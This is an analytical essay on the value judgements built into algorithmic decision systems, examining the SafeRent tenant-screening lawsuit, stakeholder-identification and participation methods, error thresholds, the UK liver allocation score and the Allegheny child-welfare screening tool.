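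Mary Louis applied for a flat managed by a company called Metropolitan. She had a housing voucher, under which a public agency pays part of the rent directly to the landlord, in her case about 69 per cent. Metropolitan rejected her because her score, which did not include the voucher, was too low. When she offered references from landlords and employers, the company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She ended up in a more expensive flat with fewer amenities, in an area with a high crime rate.

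Louis and another voucher holder, Monica Douglas, both Black, sued in May 2022 under the Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law. They argued that the score's reliance on credit history led landlords to reject Black and Hispanic applicants and voucher holders more often. In October 2021 the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for White consumers. SafeRent replied that the complaint contained no figures on who had got housing, that credit history was only one input to the score, and that landlords made the decisions. Kelley let the discrimination claims go ahead in July 2023. At that stage a judge must accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, and the parties settled before those allegations were tested at trial.

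### Following the arrows to people

The system that Louis described has a simple graph:

credit and eviction records → score → landlord's decision → where the applicant lives

The landlord's income has another:

voucher → rent received ← tenant's own payments

The score has no arrow from the voucher, and its absence matters. Let R be the monthly rent, v the share that the voucher pays, and q the probability that the tenant misses their own share in a given month. The landlord's expected loss is

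q × (1 − v) × R.

Suppose the rent is $2,000 and q is 5 per cent. A tenant without a voucher then costs the landlord $100 a month on average, and a tenant with Louis's voucher costs $31. Her q would have to be about 16 per cent for the two to be equally risky. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the tenants, says vouchers cover more than 73 per cent of the rent on average, which would make the difference larger.

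This calculation leaves out damage and the cost of eviction, so it can't show that Louis was a safe tenant. An industry brief, CDIA's *Memorandum in Support of Defendant SafeRent Solutions, LLC’s Motion to Dismiss* (2023), argues that credit history is important for managing landlords' risk. Credit history may well help to predict q, but a score that tracks only q will misjudge voucher holders even for a landlord who cares only about rent.

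Refusing a rental application affects the applicant and everyone who would have moved in with them, including children who may have to change schools. The public agency also has an interest, because a housing voucher is of no use until a landlord accepts its holder.

Lenders and courts keep the records, but the applicants supplied the data when they borrowed money or went through an eviction, often years earlier and for reasons unrelated to the flat they now want.

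A tenant-screening company's data can miss some of the people it harms. Nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have paid, and some people never apply. The Community Action Agency of Somerville, a nonprofit that helps low-income renters and joined the suit, said it could not regularly encourage clients to apply to landlords who used SafeRent. Many of these clients had excellent histories as tenants but owed money for other things. Clients who don't apply for this reason never receive a score, so the company's data doesn't record the harm to them.

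*Who is harmed by errors?* Imagine that 100 people apply and 20 of them would fall behind with the rent. A strict score cutoff rejects 40 people, including 15 of those 20. The landlord accepts five tenants who fall behind and turns away 25 applicants who would have paid. The landlord can count the five and complain to the vendor about them. The other kind of error harms the 25, but neither the landlord nor the vendor can count them. A vendor that listens only to its customers will therefore keep hearing that the score is too lenient.

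### Users and human data points

Software designers have long studied what users need, and in this case the users are landlords. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019) asks designers to consider both *direct stakeholders*, the people who interact with a system, and *indirect stakeholders*, the people it affects who don't use it. Its example is a medical record system for doctors, nurses and insurers, which can help or harm patients who never touch it. One common indirect role is the "human data point", a person whose details are in a system they cannot look into. A rental applicant fits that description well.

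Friedman and Hendry define stakeholders by role because the same person can hold several roles. A police officer uses the camera in her patrol car while on duty, and a colleague's camera may film her on an evening walk. Similarly, a landlord who moves to another city may be scored as a rental applicant there.

They also distinguish between the role that designers expect and atypical roles, including malicious ones. This distinction is useful for tenant screening. Massachusetts forbids landlords to reject people for having a voucher, but a landlord who wanted to do so could set a high minimum score and blame the software. Kelley cited an earlier ruling that raised a similar concern, that landlords could discriminate through an intermediary if the law did not cover screening companies.

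The method has no rule for when to stop adding people. Friedman and Hendry concede that no procedure guarantees a complete list, and that over a long enough period a new technology may affect all of humanity. They ask designers to justify including the groups with a lot at stake, and consider it equally important to explain why others can be left out. In practice, designers can stop when another pass along the arrows adds nobody whose interests could change the target, the data or the cutoff.

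### Why power is a poor guide

A team can't give everyone on a long list the same attention. The best-known account of how managers choose is *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997). It argues that managers give a group more attention when they see more of three attributes in it. *Power* is the ability to make the organisation do something, *legitimacy* means that a claim is proper, and *urgency* means that the claim is pressing and important to whoever makes it. Someone with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power is a *dependent* stakeholder, who needs a more powerful party to take up the claim.

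Louis was in that position on the day Metropolitan rejected her. By the time she had lawyers, a lawsuit and a supporting brief from the federal government, both companies had to take notice. Her claim was no more legitimate than before, and in one respect it was less urgent, because she had already had to take a worse flat.

The theory describes what managers do, so a team that uses it to decide whose interests count will repeat the managers' omissions. Power is the most problematic criterion because power over a business often comes from being able to leave. A landlord who dislikes SafeRent's reports can buy another company's, but an applicant can't choose which company scores her, and a rejection hurts her more if she could get few other flats. Her lack of alternatives makes her both vulnerable and easy to ignore, so ranking people by power can nearly reverse a ranking by how badly they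 could be harmed.

A team should use each group's level of power to predict whom the project will neglect, and potential harm to decide who needs attention first. It should judge whether a claim is legitimate by what the organisation owes people, whether or not its managers currently recognise the claim.

Douglas's experience shows how much a powerful ally can matter. Another landlord had turned her down because of her SafeRent Score but allowed appeals. She appealed with the help of a local housing group and got the flat.

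### Who speaks for people outside the project

*Critical systems heuristics*, which Werner Ulrich developed in the 1980s, treats deciding whose interests to consider as a choice of boundary. Ulrich (2022) describes every such boundary as partial in two senses, since it includes only part of the situation and serves some parties better than others.

The group answers each of the method's twelve questions twice, first for how things are and then for how they ought to be. Nine questions concern the people involved in a project, who provide its motives, resources and expertise. The last three concern people who are affected by the project but not involved in it. Ulrich and Reynolds call these three questions *witness*, *emancipation* and *worldview*. These terms are difficult, and naturalsciences.ch's *Emancipatory boundary critique* recommends giving participants plain versions and including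 at least one expert and one non-expert in the discussion.

In the SafeRent case, the witness question is who represents the people the score may harm. The emancipation question is what chance those people have to put their own view and have it count, and Metropolitan had told Louis that she had none. The worldview question brings out a disagreement over whether to treat an applicant as a risk to the landlord, as the score does, or as someone the public has promised to help, as the voucher programme does.

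The questions about expertise also help identify whose interests are affected. SafeRent's score relied on records from lenders and courts. A housing agency would know how reliably its own payments arrive, but the score did not account for this.

With these answers a team can fill in a table like the following.

| Party | Interest | Possible harm | Who can speak for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with vouchers | A home that the voucher makes affordable | Rejection over debts that say little about the landlord's risk | Themselves, tenant groups, legal aid lawyers |
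| Black and Hispanic applicants without vouchers | An equal chance of a home | More rejections, if credit history weighs heavily | Themselves, fair-housing groups |
| People who don't apply | More flats to choose from | Giving up on flats they could have had | Advice agencies |
| Applicants' children | A stable home and school | A move to a worse area | Parents, teachers |
| Landlords | Rent, and a flat in good condition | Unpaid rent, and lawsuits over a score they can't inspect | Themselves, their trade associations |
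| Housing agencies | Vouchers that lead to homes | Vouchers that tenants struggle to use | Agency staff |
| SafeRent | Sales and reputation | Lost customers, legal costs | Itself, its trade association |

The column on who can speak for a party needs as much care as the others. A tenant group may know a lot about voucher holders but very little about people who have stopped looking. Sometimes an organisation has to gather the evidence itself. *Greystar faces 114 housing voucher discrimination complaints* (Han, 2026) reports that the group HRI filed complaints against the landlord Greystar in six states and Washington, D.C., after running tests that began in October 2025. The complaints are allegations, but such tests can produce evidence of refusals that a landlord's own records may not show.

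### Whom the settlement covered

The parties settled in March 2024, and the court gave its final approval on 20 November. The settlement was worth up to $2.275 million, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes for Settlement Purposes* (2024) allocates up to $1.1 million to the tenants' lawyers and the other $1.175 million to a fund for the rejected applicants, which also had to cover administrative costs and up to $10,000 each for Louis and Douglas. The court later awarded the lawyers the full $1.1 million.

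SafeRent, which sells several versions of its product, also accepted restrictions for five years. Reports under its "Affordable Model" may no longer contain a score or a recommendation based on one. Landlords who buy the "Market" or "No-Credit" versions get a score only if they certify that the applicant does not currently have a voucher. Both restrictions lift if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or a similar body acceptable to both sides, has validated the score for voucher holders. SafeRent must also teach landlords how the versions differ. The company said that defending the score would have taken time and resources away from its main business, according to *Mass rental applicants using housing vouchers settle discrimination lawsuit* (2024).

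Outside validation gives voucher holders a witness in Ulrich's sense, but the settlement still leaves some affected interests unprotected. The plaintiffs alleged that the score harmed Black and Hispanic applicants in general, but only voucher holders are eligible for payment. A Black applicant with a low credit score and no voucher got no money, and landlords can still buy a score for that person. The payments are also limited to people who sought housing and were refused, which excludes those who were discouraged from applying. Landlords also still receive background information, so they can reject a voucher holder over old debts without a score.

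The legal position of such companies is not settled either. Kelley held that the Fair Housing Act can apply to SafeRent, but six days earlier a Connecticut court had ruled for the same company, under its former name. That case concerned a different screening product, and the court found after a trial that the plaintiffs had not proved that the company made housing unavailable. A development team shouldn't wait for the courts to agree, because an applicant has an interest in how a score works whoever is liable for it.

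*People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent*, an October 2026 guest commentary in CalMatters, criticizes automated screening for leaving rejected families with little recourse.

### Whom companies actually involve

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares official advice on involving stakeholders with what companies do. The researchers read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involvement as a way to shift decision-making power towards the people affected. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

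| Group | System affects them | Team involved them |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

By comparison, 58 per cent had involved typical users. Kallina and colleagues found no significant evidence that teams were more likely to involve a group if they expected to affect it. That test is weak for the public, because only about five of the 130 respondents (4 per cent) had involved it. The counts are clearer evidence. About 36 respondents thought that their system affected the public, and at most five of them had involved it, which leaves at least 31 or so who had not. By the same reasoning, at least 28 of the 42 respondents who thought that their system affected non-users had not involved them.

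Timing was another problem, because the most common methods, prototype and usability tests, usually come after someone has fixed the objective. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objective together with users or other affected people, and nearly all said management or a client had imposed it. If SafeRent had asked voucher holders to test the wording of its rejection letters, a survey like this would have counted them as involved, even though the score would have stayed the same.

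The sample was not random. Most respondents came from a paid research panel, and the interviewees had volunteered for follow-up studies. People who volunteer to discuss participation probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the study may understate the problem. Academic projects don't seem much better at sharing decisions. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles, which found that most projects gave participants no influence over the core objectives.

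### When participation is token or extractive

Affected people should be involved because they know things that a team doesn't and have a claim to a say in decisions about their lives. Critics reply that involving them can also make a project look fair without changing it, which Sloane, Moss and colleagues call "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. A person who labels training images takes part in AI development as a worker, often for little pay and with no say in what the system is for. Consultation may be a single meeting, but participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which participants hold some power.

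In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues warn that participation can be extractive, when a community contributes knowledge or data and the benefits go elsewhere. For instance, a renter might explain to a screening company how she juggles bills in a bad month, and the company might turn this into a new warning sign for landlords. The paper also discusses a better example, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, which collected recordings to build speech tools for the Māori language and kept control of the data.

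Kallina's interviews support the critics. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what stakeholders told them could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". But the same study suggests that legal requirements can give outsiders some influence. Only 28 per cent of survey respondents said that they involved stakeholders to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked this as their second most important reason. SafeRent agreed to change its reports after it was sued. Participation seems most likely to matter where participants could also turn to a court or a regulator.

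Before the first meeting, a team should write down which decisions are still open and what will happen if participants reject the whole project. If nothing important is open to change, it is more honest to call the exercise user testing. Even a formal body may only be able to advise, as is the case with Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients. The team should also pay participants and agree on who may use what they say.

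Some developers now ask a language model to play the stakeholders. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) describes a system, applied to three use cases, that assesses an AI application's risks from several parties' points of view, states the resulting policies as rules and shows where they conflict. This could help a team think of parties it had missed, but the model's output is much weaker evidence of what those parties want, especially as language models sometimes invent links in causal diagrams. A team could have a model list the harms of a screening score, then interview voucher holders and check which harms each source missed. The advice agency's clients who never applied would make a good test.

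### Disagreement, and people who cannot speak

Stakeholders often want different things. Friedman and Hendry advise against calling every disagreement a trade-off, because designers then assume that one side has to lose. They prefer the term *value tension*, which leaves room for a design that respects both sides. For example, a score that counted the voucher's share of the rent would help voucher holders and also give landlords a better estimate of their losses.

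Other disagreements in this case have no such solution. Removing credit history might help Black and Hispanic applicants without vouchers, but it could hurt an applicant who has always paid her debts and has no other way to prove that she is reliable. Some voucher holders are in her position, so no single representative can speak for all voucher holders. Friedman and Hendry admit that their approach has no principled way of weighing one party's interests against another's. The team still has to choose, and it should record who objected and why it overruled them, which an average of everyone's ratings would hide.

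Some stakeholders can't take part. BetterEvaluation's *Critical system heuristics* says that someone else must argue for some of them, including future generations and non-human nature. Friedman and Hendry count snow leopards as direct stakeholders in the tracking collars that help wardens protect them from poachers. Although the leopards can't be interviewed, wardens can count how many survive.

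The team should similarly check whether those who speak for children in rented homes represent the children's interests. A parent who urgently needs a flat may not want to argue with the landlord about how the system works, and a tenant group may have other priorities. Where possible, the team should also look at what happens to the children, such as how often they change schools after a rejection. SafeRent's records probably wouldn't show that, so someone would have to ask the schools or the families.

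## Finding the value judgements in a formulation

People can agree on every fact about a system and still object to it, because its design also rests on value judgements. These *normative assumptions* are easy to miss when they are part of a statement that looks factual. For example, a hospital checking the claim "Patients with the highest scores have the greatest health needs" against its medical records has to decide what a need is. If it counts chronic conditions, two mild illnesses make a greater need than a single agonising one.

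### Mixed claims

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls statements like this *mixed claims*. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. The judgement may be moral, political, aesthetic or prudential (about what is good for the person in question).

One example is the claim that people with long commutes have lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, as satisfaction with life, or as flourishing, which includes competence and a sense of meaning. Each definition rules out some findings before anyone collects data. A researcher who relies on life-satisfaction questionnaires can't find that someone who complains constantly is doing well, and one who measures only emotions can't find that a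 tortured artist is.

The choice of definition can also change the answer to a policy question. Alexandrova cites a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, in which high incomes improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Kahneman later co-wrote a reanalysis, which found that emotional well-being stopped rising with income only among the unhappiest people. Given results like those from 2010, a government has to choose a definition of well-being before it can say whether growth makes its citizens better off.

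Alexandrova sees two main dangers. *Imposition* means building a view of well-being into research when the people studied have good reasons to reject it. *Inattention* means failing to notice that one has made a value judgement at all. A British Treasury economist, for example, insisted to a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis is simply what evaluation means. Three rules are meant to guard against both dangers:

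1. Find the value judgements in the methods and measures, and state them along with the alternatives.
2. Check whether the empirical result holds under all the definitions that people disagree about. If it does, the disagreement doesn't matter for this purpose.
3. If it doesn't hold, let the affected people take part in choosing the definition.

The hospital software fails the second check because defining need by chronic conditions instead of costs changed which patients ranked highest. Under the third rule, the hospital should not have left the choice of definition to a software company.

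Alexandrova gives an example of consultation: between 2010 and 2012, the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the public what its measure of national well-being should contain. The resulting measure combined reported happiness with facts such as life expectancy. Alexandrova would go further and bring researchers, policymakers and a representative sample of affected people together to deliberate, but concedes that this is expensive and may not work.

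### The case for keeping values out

Under the *value-free ideal*, scientists establish facts and leave moral and political choices to others. The philosopher Ernest Nagel argued in 1961 that such a social science is possible. He distinguished *appraising*, in which a scientist endorses a standard, from *estimating*, in which the scientist only reports how far something meets it. Scientists can then restate claims that mix facts and values as conditionals, such as "If need means next year's spending, this patient is in great need." A scientist can say this without accepting that definition of need.

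Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose which conditionals to study, and that similar choices come up throughout the work. Leaving all these choices to philosophers or politicians would also waste what scientists have learned. Developmental psychologists, for example, consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know how living in institutions affected orphans.

In *Values in science*, Peters (2020) defends the conditional version. Researchers could adopt the definition that most people in a community accept, or report how many accept each definition. They might also study a definition simply because nobody has studied it yet. Politicians who did their job properly would listen to what the psychologists know about orphans.

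These replies work better for research than for a deployed system. A paper never has to settle whether its "if" clause is true, but a hospital that uses the conditional to assign nurses has accepted spending as the definition of need, at least for that decision. The dispute makes little difference to what a development team should do first, because Alexandrova and Peters both want the definition stated. The team can put the "if" clause in the problem statement.

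### How an error threshold weighs harms

Value judgements can enter even when everyone agrees on the definitions. Richard Rudner pointed out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. It takes more evidence to declare a drug free of a lethal ingredient than to declare a batch of belt buckles free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake *inductive risk*.

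For a model that produces probabilities, the argument takes a simple form. Let p be the probability that a child will come to harm unless the county investigates, and suppose that an investigation would prevent it. Let M be the cost of missing such a child and F the cost of investigating a family for nothing. Investigating is better on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

If missing a child is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, the county should investigate when the risk is above 10 per cent. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20 per cent. Any threshold t also implies a ratio, M / F = (1 − t) / t. A county that investigates above 5 per cent is therefore treating a missed child as 19 times as bad as a needless investigation, whether or not anyone there has considered that ratio.

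This holds only if the probabilities are accurate and the county can investigate as many families as it likes. If it has staff for only 200 investigations, the budget determines the threshold, and the people who set the budget have made the judgement about harm.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the claim that the probability is correct.

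In machine learning, Jeffrey's division of labour would have the developer supply the probability and the county set the threshold, but developers often have to simplify the numbers. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) reports an interview with a machine learning scientist who showed users "high", "medium" and "low" instead of exact confidence scores, because users would have read too much into the difference between 0.95 and 0.97. This meant that the scientist drew the line between medium and high.

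In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier choices, such as how to classify ambiguous evidence. She also argued that values may influence how much evidence is enough but must not take the place of evidence. For example, a county may set a low threshold because harm to a child is terrible, but it must not raise its estimate of a particular family's risk for that reason.

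### Which values are legitimate?

Few people who study the ethics of machine learning still think a system can be free of values, so the current debate is about which values are acceptable. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* compares several ways of deciding this. Some writers approve or reject particular values, such as fairness. Many engineers accept any value that doesn't make the model perform worse. Douglas limits the role a value may play. Other proposals depend on whether a choice meets the expectations of those who rely on it, or whether the whole institution around the research is sound.

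The two most common approaches each have a weakness. A list of approved values will not settle much in a society whose members rank those values differently, and a system can perform well while causing harm that the metrics don't record. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* proposes that any approach should at least lead to systems that are adequate for a particular purpose, given their users, methods and background conditions.

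It discusses a recruitment tool that rates the sentiment of CVs. The tool rates a phrase about being highly motivated as positive and one about being interested in a software role as neutral. It could classify sentiment perfectly and still be a poor way to hire, especially if some applicants come from places where people don't praise themselves. The proposed test rightly rejects this tool, but is less helpful when parties want different things from a system. For example, a tenant-screening score may serve a landlord's purpose and defeat an applicant's.

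*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) treats examining value judgements as part of doing careful work. *Normative rigor*, one of its six kinds of rigour, means examining which norms, values and beliefs influence a project, whether the researchers have stated them clearly, and whether they are appropriate. One example is research that uses AI personas in place of human study participants. That research prioritises speed and scale, but the studies it is supposed to support often prioritise participation and hearing from people directly, and a more accurate persona won't remove the conflict. Readers can check whether a team has stated its values, but they can argue about whether those values are appropriate only once the team has stated them.

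### Six places to look

A team can find many of its value judgements by treating the formulation as an argument and looking for missing premises. CarCorp's formulation reads, "Dealers rarely finance people with scores below 500, so we won't send them those people." The conclusion follows only with a further premise, such as "An applicant who will probably be refused has no claim to be considered." The team can test whether a missing premise matters by supposing it is false and checking whether the conclusion still stands.

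The table lists six places where such premises tend to be. Most of the examples come from systems already described.

| Where to look | Example | Missing premise | Who could reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluative word with a numerical definition | A "good" lead has a credit score above 500 | People below 500 have no claim to be considered | An applicant with 480 whom some dealer would finance |
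| The time horizon | Wisconsin predicts who will finish school on time | Finishing a year late is as bad as never finishing | A pupil who lost a year to illness |
| The population left out | The care software needs a year of insurance claims | Places should go to people with insurance | An uninsured patient at the same hospital |
| The cost of each error | A strict cutoff rejects 15 tenants who would fall behind and 25 who would pay | Sparing the landlord 15 bad tenancies justifies refusing 25 good tenants | Any of the 25 |
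| The baseline for comparison | A county compares its tool with call workers' past decisions | Those decisions were an acceptable standard | A family that the workers investigated for nothing |
| The options excluded | A school district pays for a warning system | Finding pupils at risk deserves the money more than helping them | A teacher who already knows which pupils are struggling |

An objection is reasonable if it gives a reason that people in other positions could recognise, such as "I would have paid, and you had the information to know it." Losing out is not enough, because even the landlord's worst tenant would prefer a lower cutoff. This test borrows from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it could reasonably be rejected.

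The last row is easy to skip, because nobody is likely to suggest not building a model when management has called a meeting to plan one. A team should therefore write down the best alternative that doesn't use prediction, along with its cost.

The six rows won't catch everything. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, examined a paper which showed that collecting more data about a disadvantaged group could make a model fairer without reducing its accuracy. The mathematics was sound, but the proposal assumed that it is acceptable to watch that group more closely, when its members may already be under more surveillance than anyone else. Cooper recommends varying normative assumptions as researchers vary mathematical ones. Here, a team could ask how much extra surveillance would be tolerable for a given gain in fairness. A few well-chosen facts might be enough to test the assumption.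 For a choice of target, the team can also compute how much the results change when a different target is used.

The wording of a premise also matters. *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models* (Fish and Stark, 2021) argues that everyone affected by a model should be able to draw meaningful conclusions from it about both the world and the values involved. "The false-positive cost is 1" doesn't meet that standard, but it would if rewritten as "We treat a needless investigation as one ninth as bad as a missed child", which a parent could dispute.

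### Two older methods

Management researchers and policy analysts worked on this problem long before machine learning teams did. Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff's *Challenging Strategic Planning Assumptions* (1981) described a method called *strategic assumption surfacing and testing*.

1. The organiser divides people into groups that differ as much as possible and gives each group a different plan to defend.
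2. Each group lists the stakeholders on whom its plan depends, and writes down what it must assume about each of them for the plan to succeed.
3. The group plots each assumption by how important it is and how certain. Those that are important but uncertain need the most attention.
4. The groups debate one another's assumptions and try to agree on a revised set. Where they can't, they look for evidence.

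In a well-known case, managers at a drug company disagreed about whether to raise or lower a price. Those who wanted to raise it turned out to be assuming that doctors didn't care what a drug cost, and the others that they did. At CarCorp, one group could have defended matching and another the threshold of 500. The first group would soon have asked what the second was assuming about people with a score of 480.

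Some experimental evidence supports this kind of organised disagreement. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students work on a company's problem. The groups that used structured debate produced better assumptions and recommendations than those that sought consensus. But the consensus groups were happier with the result and more willing to keep working together, and a manager may well notice this before the difference in quality.

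In *Analysing Policy*, Carol Bacchi (2009) starts from the proposed solution, because what people propose to do about something shows what they think the problem is. For example, a government that offers training courses to get more women into senior jobs is treating women's lack of training as the problem, although employers' habits might matter more. Bacchi asks what the problem is represented to be, what that representation assumes, how it came about, what it leaves unexamined and what effects it has. She also asks how people have spread and defended the representation, and how they might replace it. Analysts then have to apply the same questions to their own account.

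A tool that ranks calls to a child-welfare hotline frames the problem as the county's failure to identify dangerous parents. That leaves unexamined whether some families mainly lack money or decent housing. If the county thought they did, it might spend less on ranking calls and more on helping families pay rent.

Mason and Mitroff's method is better for choosing between plans that share a goal, but it seldom leads analysts to question the goal. Bacchi's questions do, but they provide no way to decide which representation of the problem is best, and they have no set stopping point. The table of six places is quicker than either method but can miss what they find. It is sensible to use Bacchi's questions before deciding to build anything, the table once there is a draft formulation, and Mason and Mitroff's debate when two formulations remain.

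### Five years of benefit

The UK's system for allocating donated livers shows how much can depend on a time horizon. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the country has matched livers to adults since 2018 using a Transplant Benefit Score, which helps to place each liver with the patient most likely to benefit. The organisation expected the scheme to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

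"Benefit" is the evaluative word, and it has a numerical definition. Let L₁ be the number of years that a patient would live with the transplant and L₀ the number without it. The score estimates the average of

min(L₁, 5) − min(L₀, 5).

It does not count survival beyond five years. Suppose a hypothetical 30-year-old would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 25 with one, while a hypothetical 62-year-old would live 0.7 years without one and 12 with one.

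| Horizon | Gain for the 30-year-old (years) | Gain for the 62-year-old (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 10 years | 7.6 | 9.3 |
| 20 years | 17.6 | 11.3 |
| Lifetime | 22.6 | 11.3 |

The younger patient gains twice as many years of life but ranks lower with a five-year or ten-year horizon. That patient ranks higher only when the horizon exceeds 13.7 years.

Real patients show a similar pattern. When researchers applied the score to 1,808 people assessed in Edinburgh, the median benefit was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49. Standard measures of liver disease severity did not differ by age. With a transplant, the model predicted 1,599 days of life for the older group and 1,573 for the younger, both near the five-year limit of about 1,826 days. Without one, it predicted 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. Nearly all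 of the difference in benefit therefore comes from predicted survival without a transplant. The five-year limit excludes the many later years that could have outweighed this difference.

BBC News reported in *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they become.

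The missing premise is that years of life after the fifth don't count when choosing between patients. A 30-year-old could reasonably reject it, particularly since the scheme's stated aim is to gain more years of life. One defence is that predictions for later years are less reliable, because the records don't follow patients for long enough. Another is that a five-year limit gives the same credit to everyone who is likely to survive that long, so an older patient doesn't miss out on a liver merely for having fewer years left. That patient could reasonably reject a lifetime horizon, and no choice of horizon is neutral between younger and older patients. But the first defence is about convenience, and nobody should present it to a young patient as an argument about fairness.

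Even with a longer horizon, younger patients would rank too low if the model overestimated how long they would survive without a transplant. This is a concern because the waiting-list data may be biased.

The scheme was still running in October 2025, when NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reported on data up to September of that year. The organisation updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. In May 2023 it removed whether a patient was in hospital from the part of the score for people without cancer. The review does not describe either update as changing the five-year horizon. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults on the non-emergency list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining it. Since then the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. BBC News also reported the organisation's defence that it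 has to make difficult decisions and that the system is saving lives.

One value judgement in the scheme is much easier to see. About a tenth of the livers that reach the non-emergency stage go at random to a separate list for people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, which can ruin a life without making death likely. A score based on survival would rank these patients low, but someone decided they should get a share anyway. Because that share is stated as a number, anyone who thinks a tenth is too little can object.

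### The Allegheny screening tool, choice by choice

Since 2016, Allegheny County has used a predictive model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, on calls to its child-welfare hotline. The tool estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, and gives call workers a score from 1 to 20. Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, audited the tool for the values in its design. They mainly argue that the developers made policy when they settled seemingly technical details.

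Choosing which records to use involves a value judgement. The model draws on county databases, including those on jail, juvenile probation and publicly funded mental health care. Families who depend on public services have more records there than families who pay for a private therapist. Anyone who chooses these records assumes it is fair to count the use of a public service against a parent. A mother who sought treatment for depression could disagree, and might wonder whether to seek treatment again.

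Choosing features involves deciding how long a person's past should count. Some features record whether a person has ever been in the county jail or ever appeared in another system, and once set, they can never return to zero. Using them assumes that no amount of time or change entitles someone to a clean record, which a father who left jail fifteen years ago has good reason to dispute.

*How to score a household.* The model scores each child on a call, and the worker sees the highest score. This treats a household as if it were as risky as its highest-scoring child, which puts large families at a disadvantage. If each child had an independent 5 per cent chance of a top score, a one-child family would get one 5 per cent of the time and a four-child family 19 per cent of the time. Siblings share much of their history, so the real difference is smaller. A defender of this rule could say that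 one child in danger is reason enough to visit.

*How to turn probabilities into scores.* The scores from 1 to 20 come from dividing cases into 20 equal groups by predicted risk. A score of 20 means that a child ranked in the top 5 per cent of the cases used to set the scale, but does not directly measure how likely removal is. If the county redrew the groups after a year in which every family's risk had halved, just as many children would score 20. Scoring this way assumes that a family's risk relative to others should decide how the county treats it.

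For the highest scores, the county investigates by default unless a supervisor overrides it. Somebody decided that the person who wants to leave a family alone should have to justify it. That decision weighs missed children against needless investigations, which is the same judgement as in Rudner's argument, but here it is written as an office procedure.

Gerchick and colleagues found that the tool would label Black families high risk more often than others, and that grouping and combining the scores differently would have changed the size of the gap. The county says that the tool supports workers and doesn't replace them. That is a fair reply to anyone who describes the scores as decisions, and it means that a study of scores can't show how many more Black families the county investigated. It defends the individual design choices less convincingly, since a worker who sees a score of 20 can't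 tell whether it comes from last month's arrest or a night in jail in 2005.

The audit doesn't prove that any of these choices was wrong. A county might hear all the objections and keep using the highest child's score, but it would then have a reason on record.

### Why practitioners disagree about assumptions

Many documentation forms ask teams to "list your assumptions". Mothilal's team interviewed 22 people who work on machine learning, mostly engineers, data scientists and managers, to find out how they handle such requests. The team also asked them to analyse passages from the published documentation of three large language models.

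The interviewees disagreed about what an assumption is. Some saw assumptions as things outside the project that make it possible. One developer's most basic assumption was that "human behavior can be modeled with numbers", because without it there would be no work to do. People with this view tend to treat an assumption as an axiom, a requirement or a limitation, and rarely connect it with any particular conclusion. Others found assumptions inside the work, in the quality of the data, the model's specification or the business objective. These are easier to examine because their purpose is clear, but they are also easy to excuse because every project needs data and nobody has time to check everything.

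People's jobs affected what they questioned. Technical staff often stopped questioning a claim once it had a number attached, such as "40% higher". A lead data scientist treated the safety reports that accompany language models like "terms and conditions" and went straight to the benchmarks. Most teams looked for assumptions only when a result surprised them. This is a bad way to find value judgements, because a model can carry out a questionable judgement perfectly without producing a surprising result.

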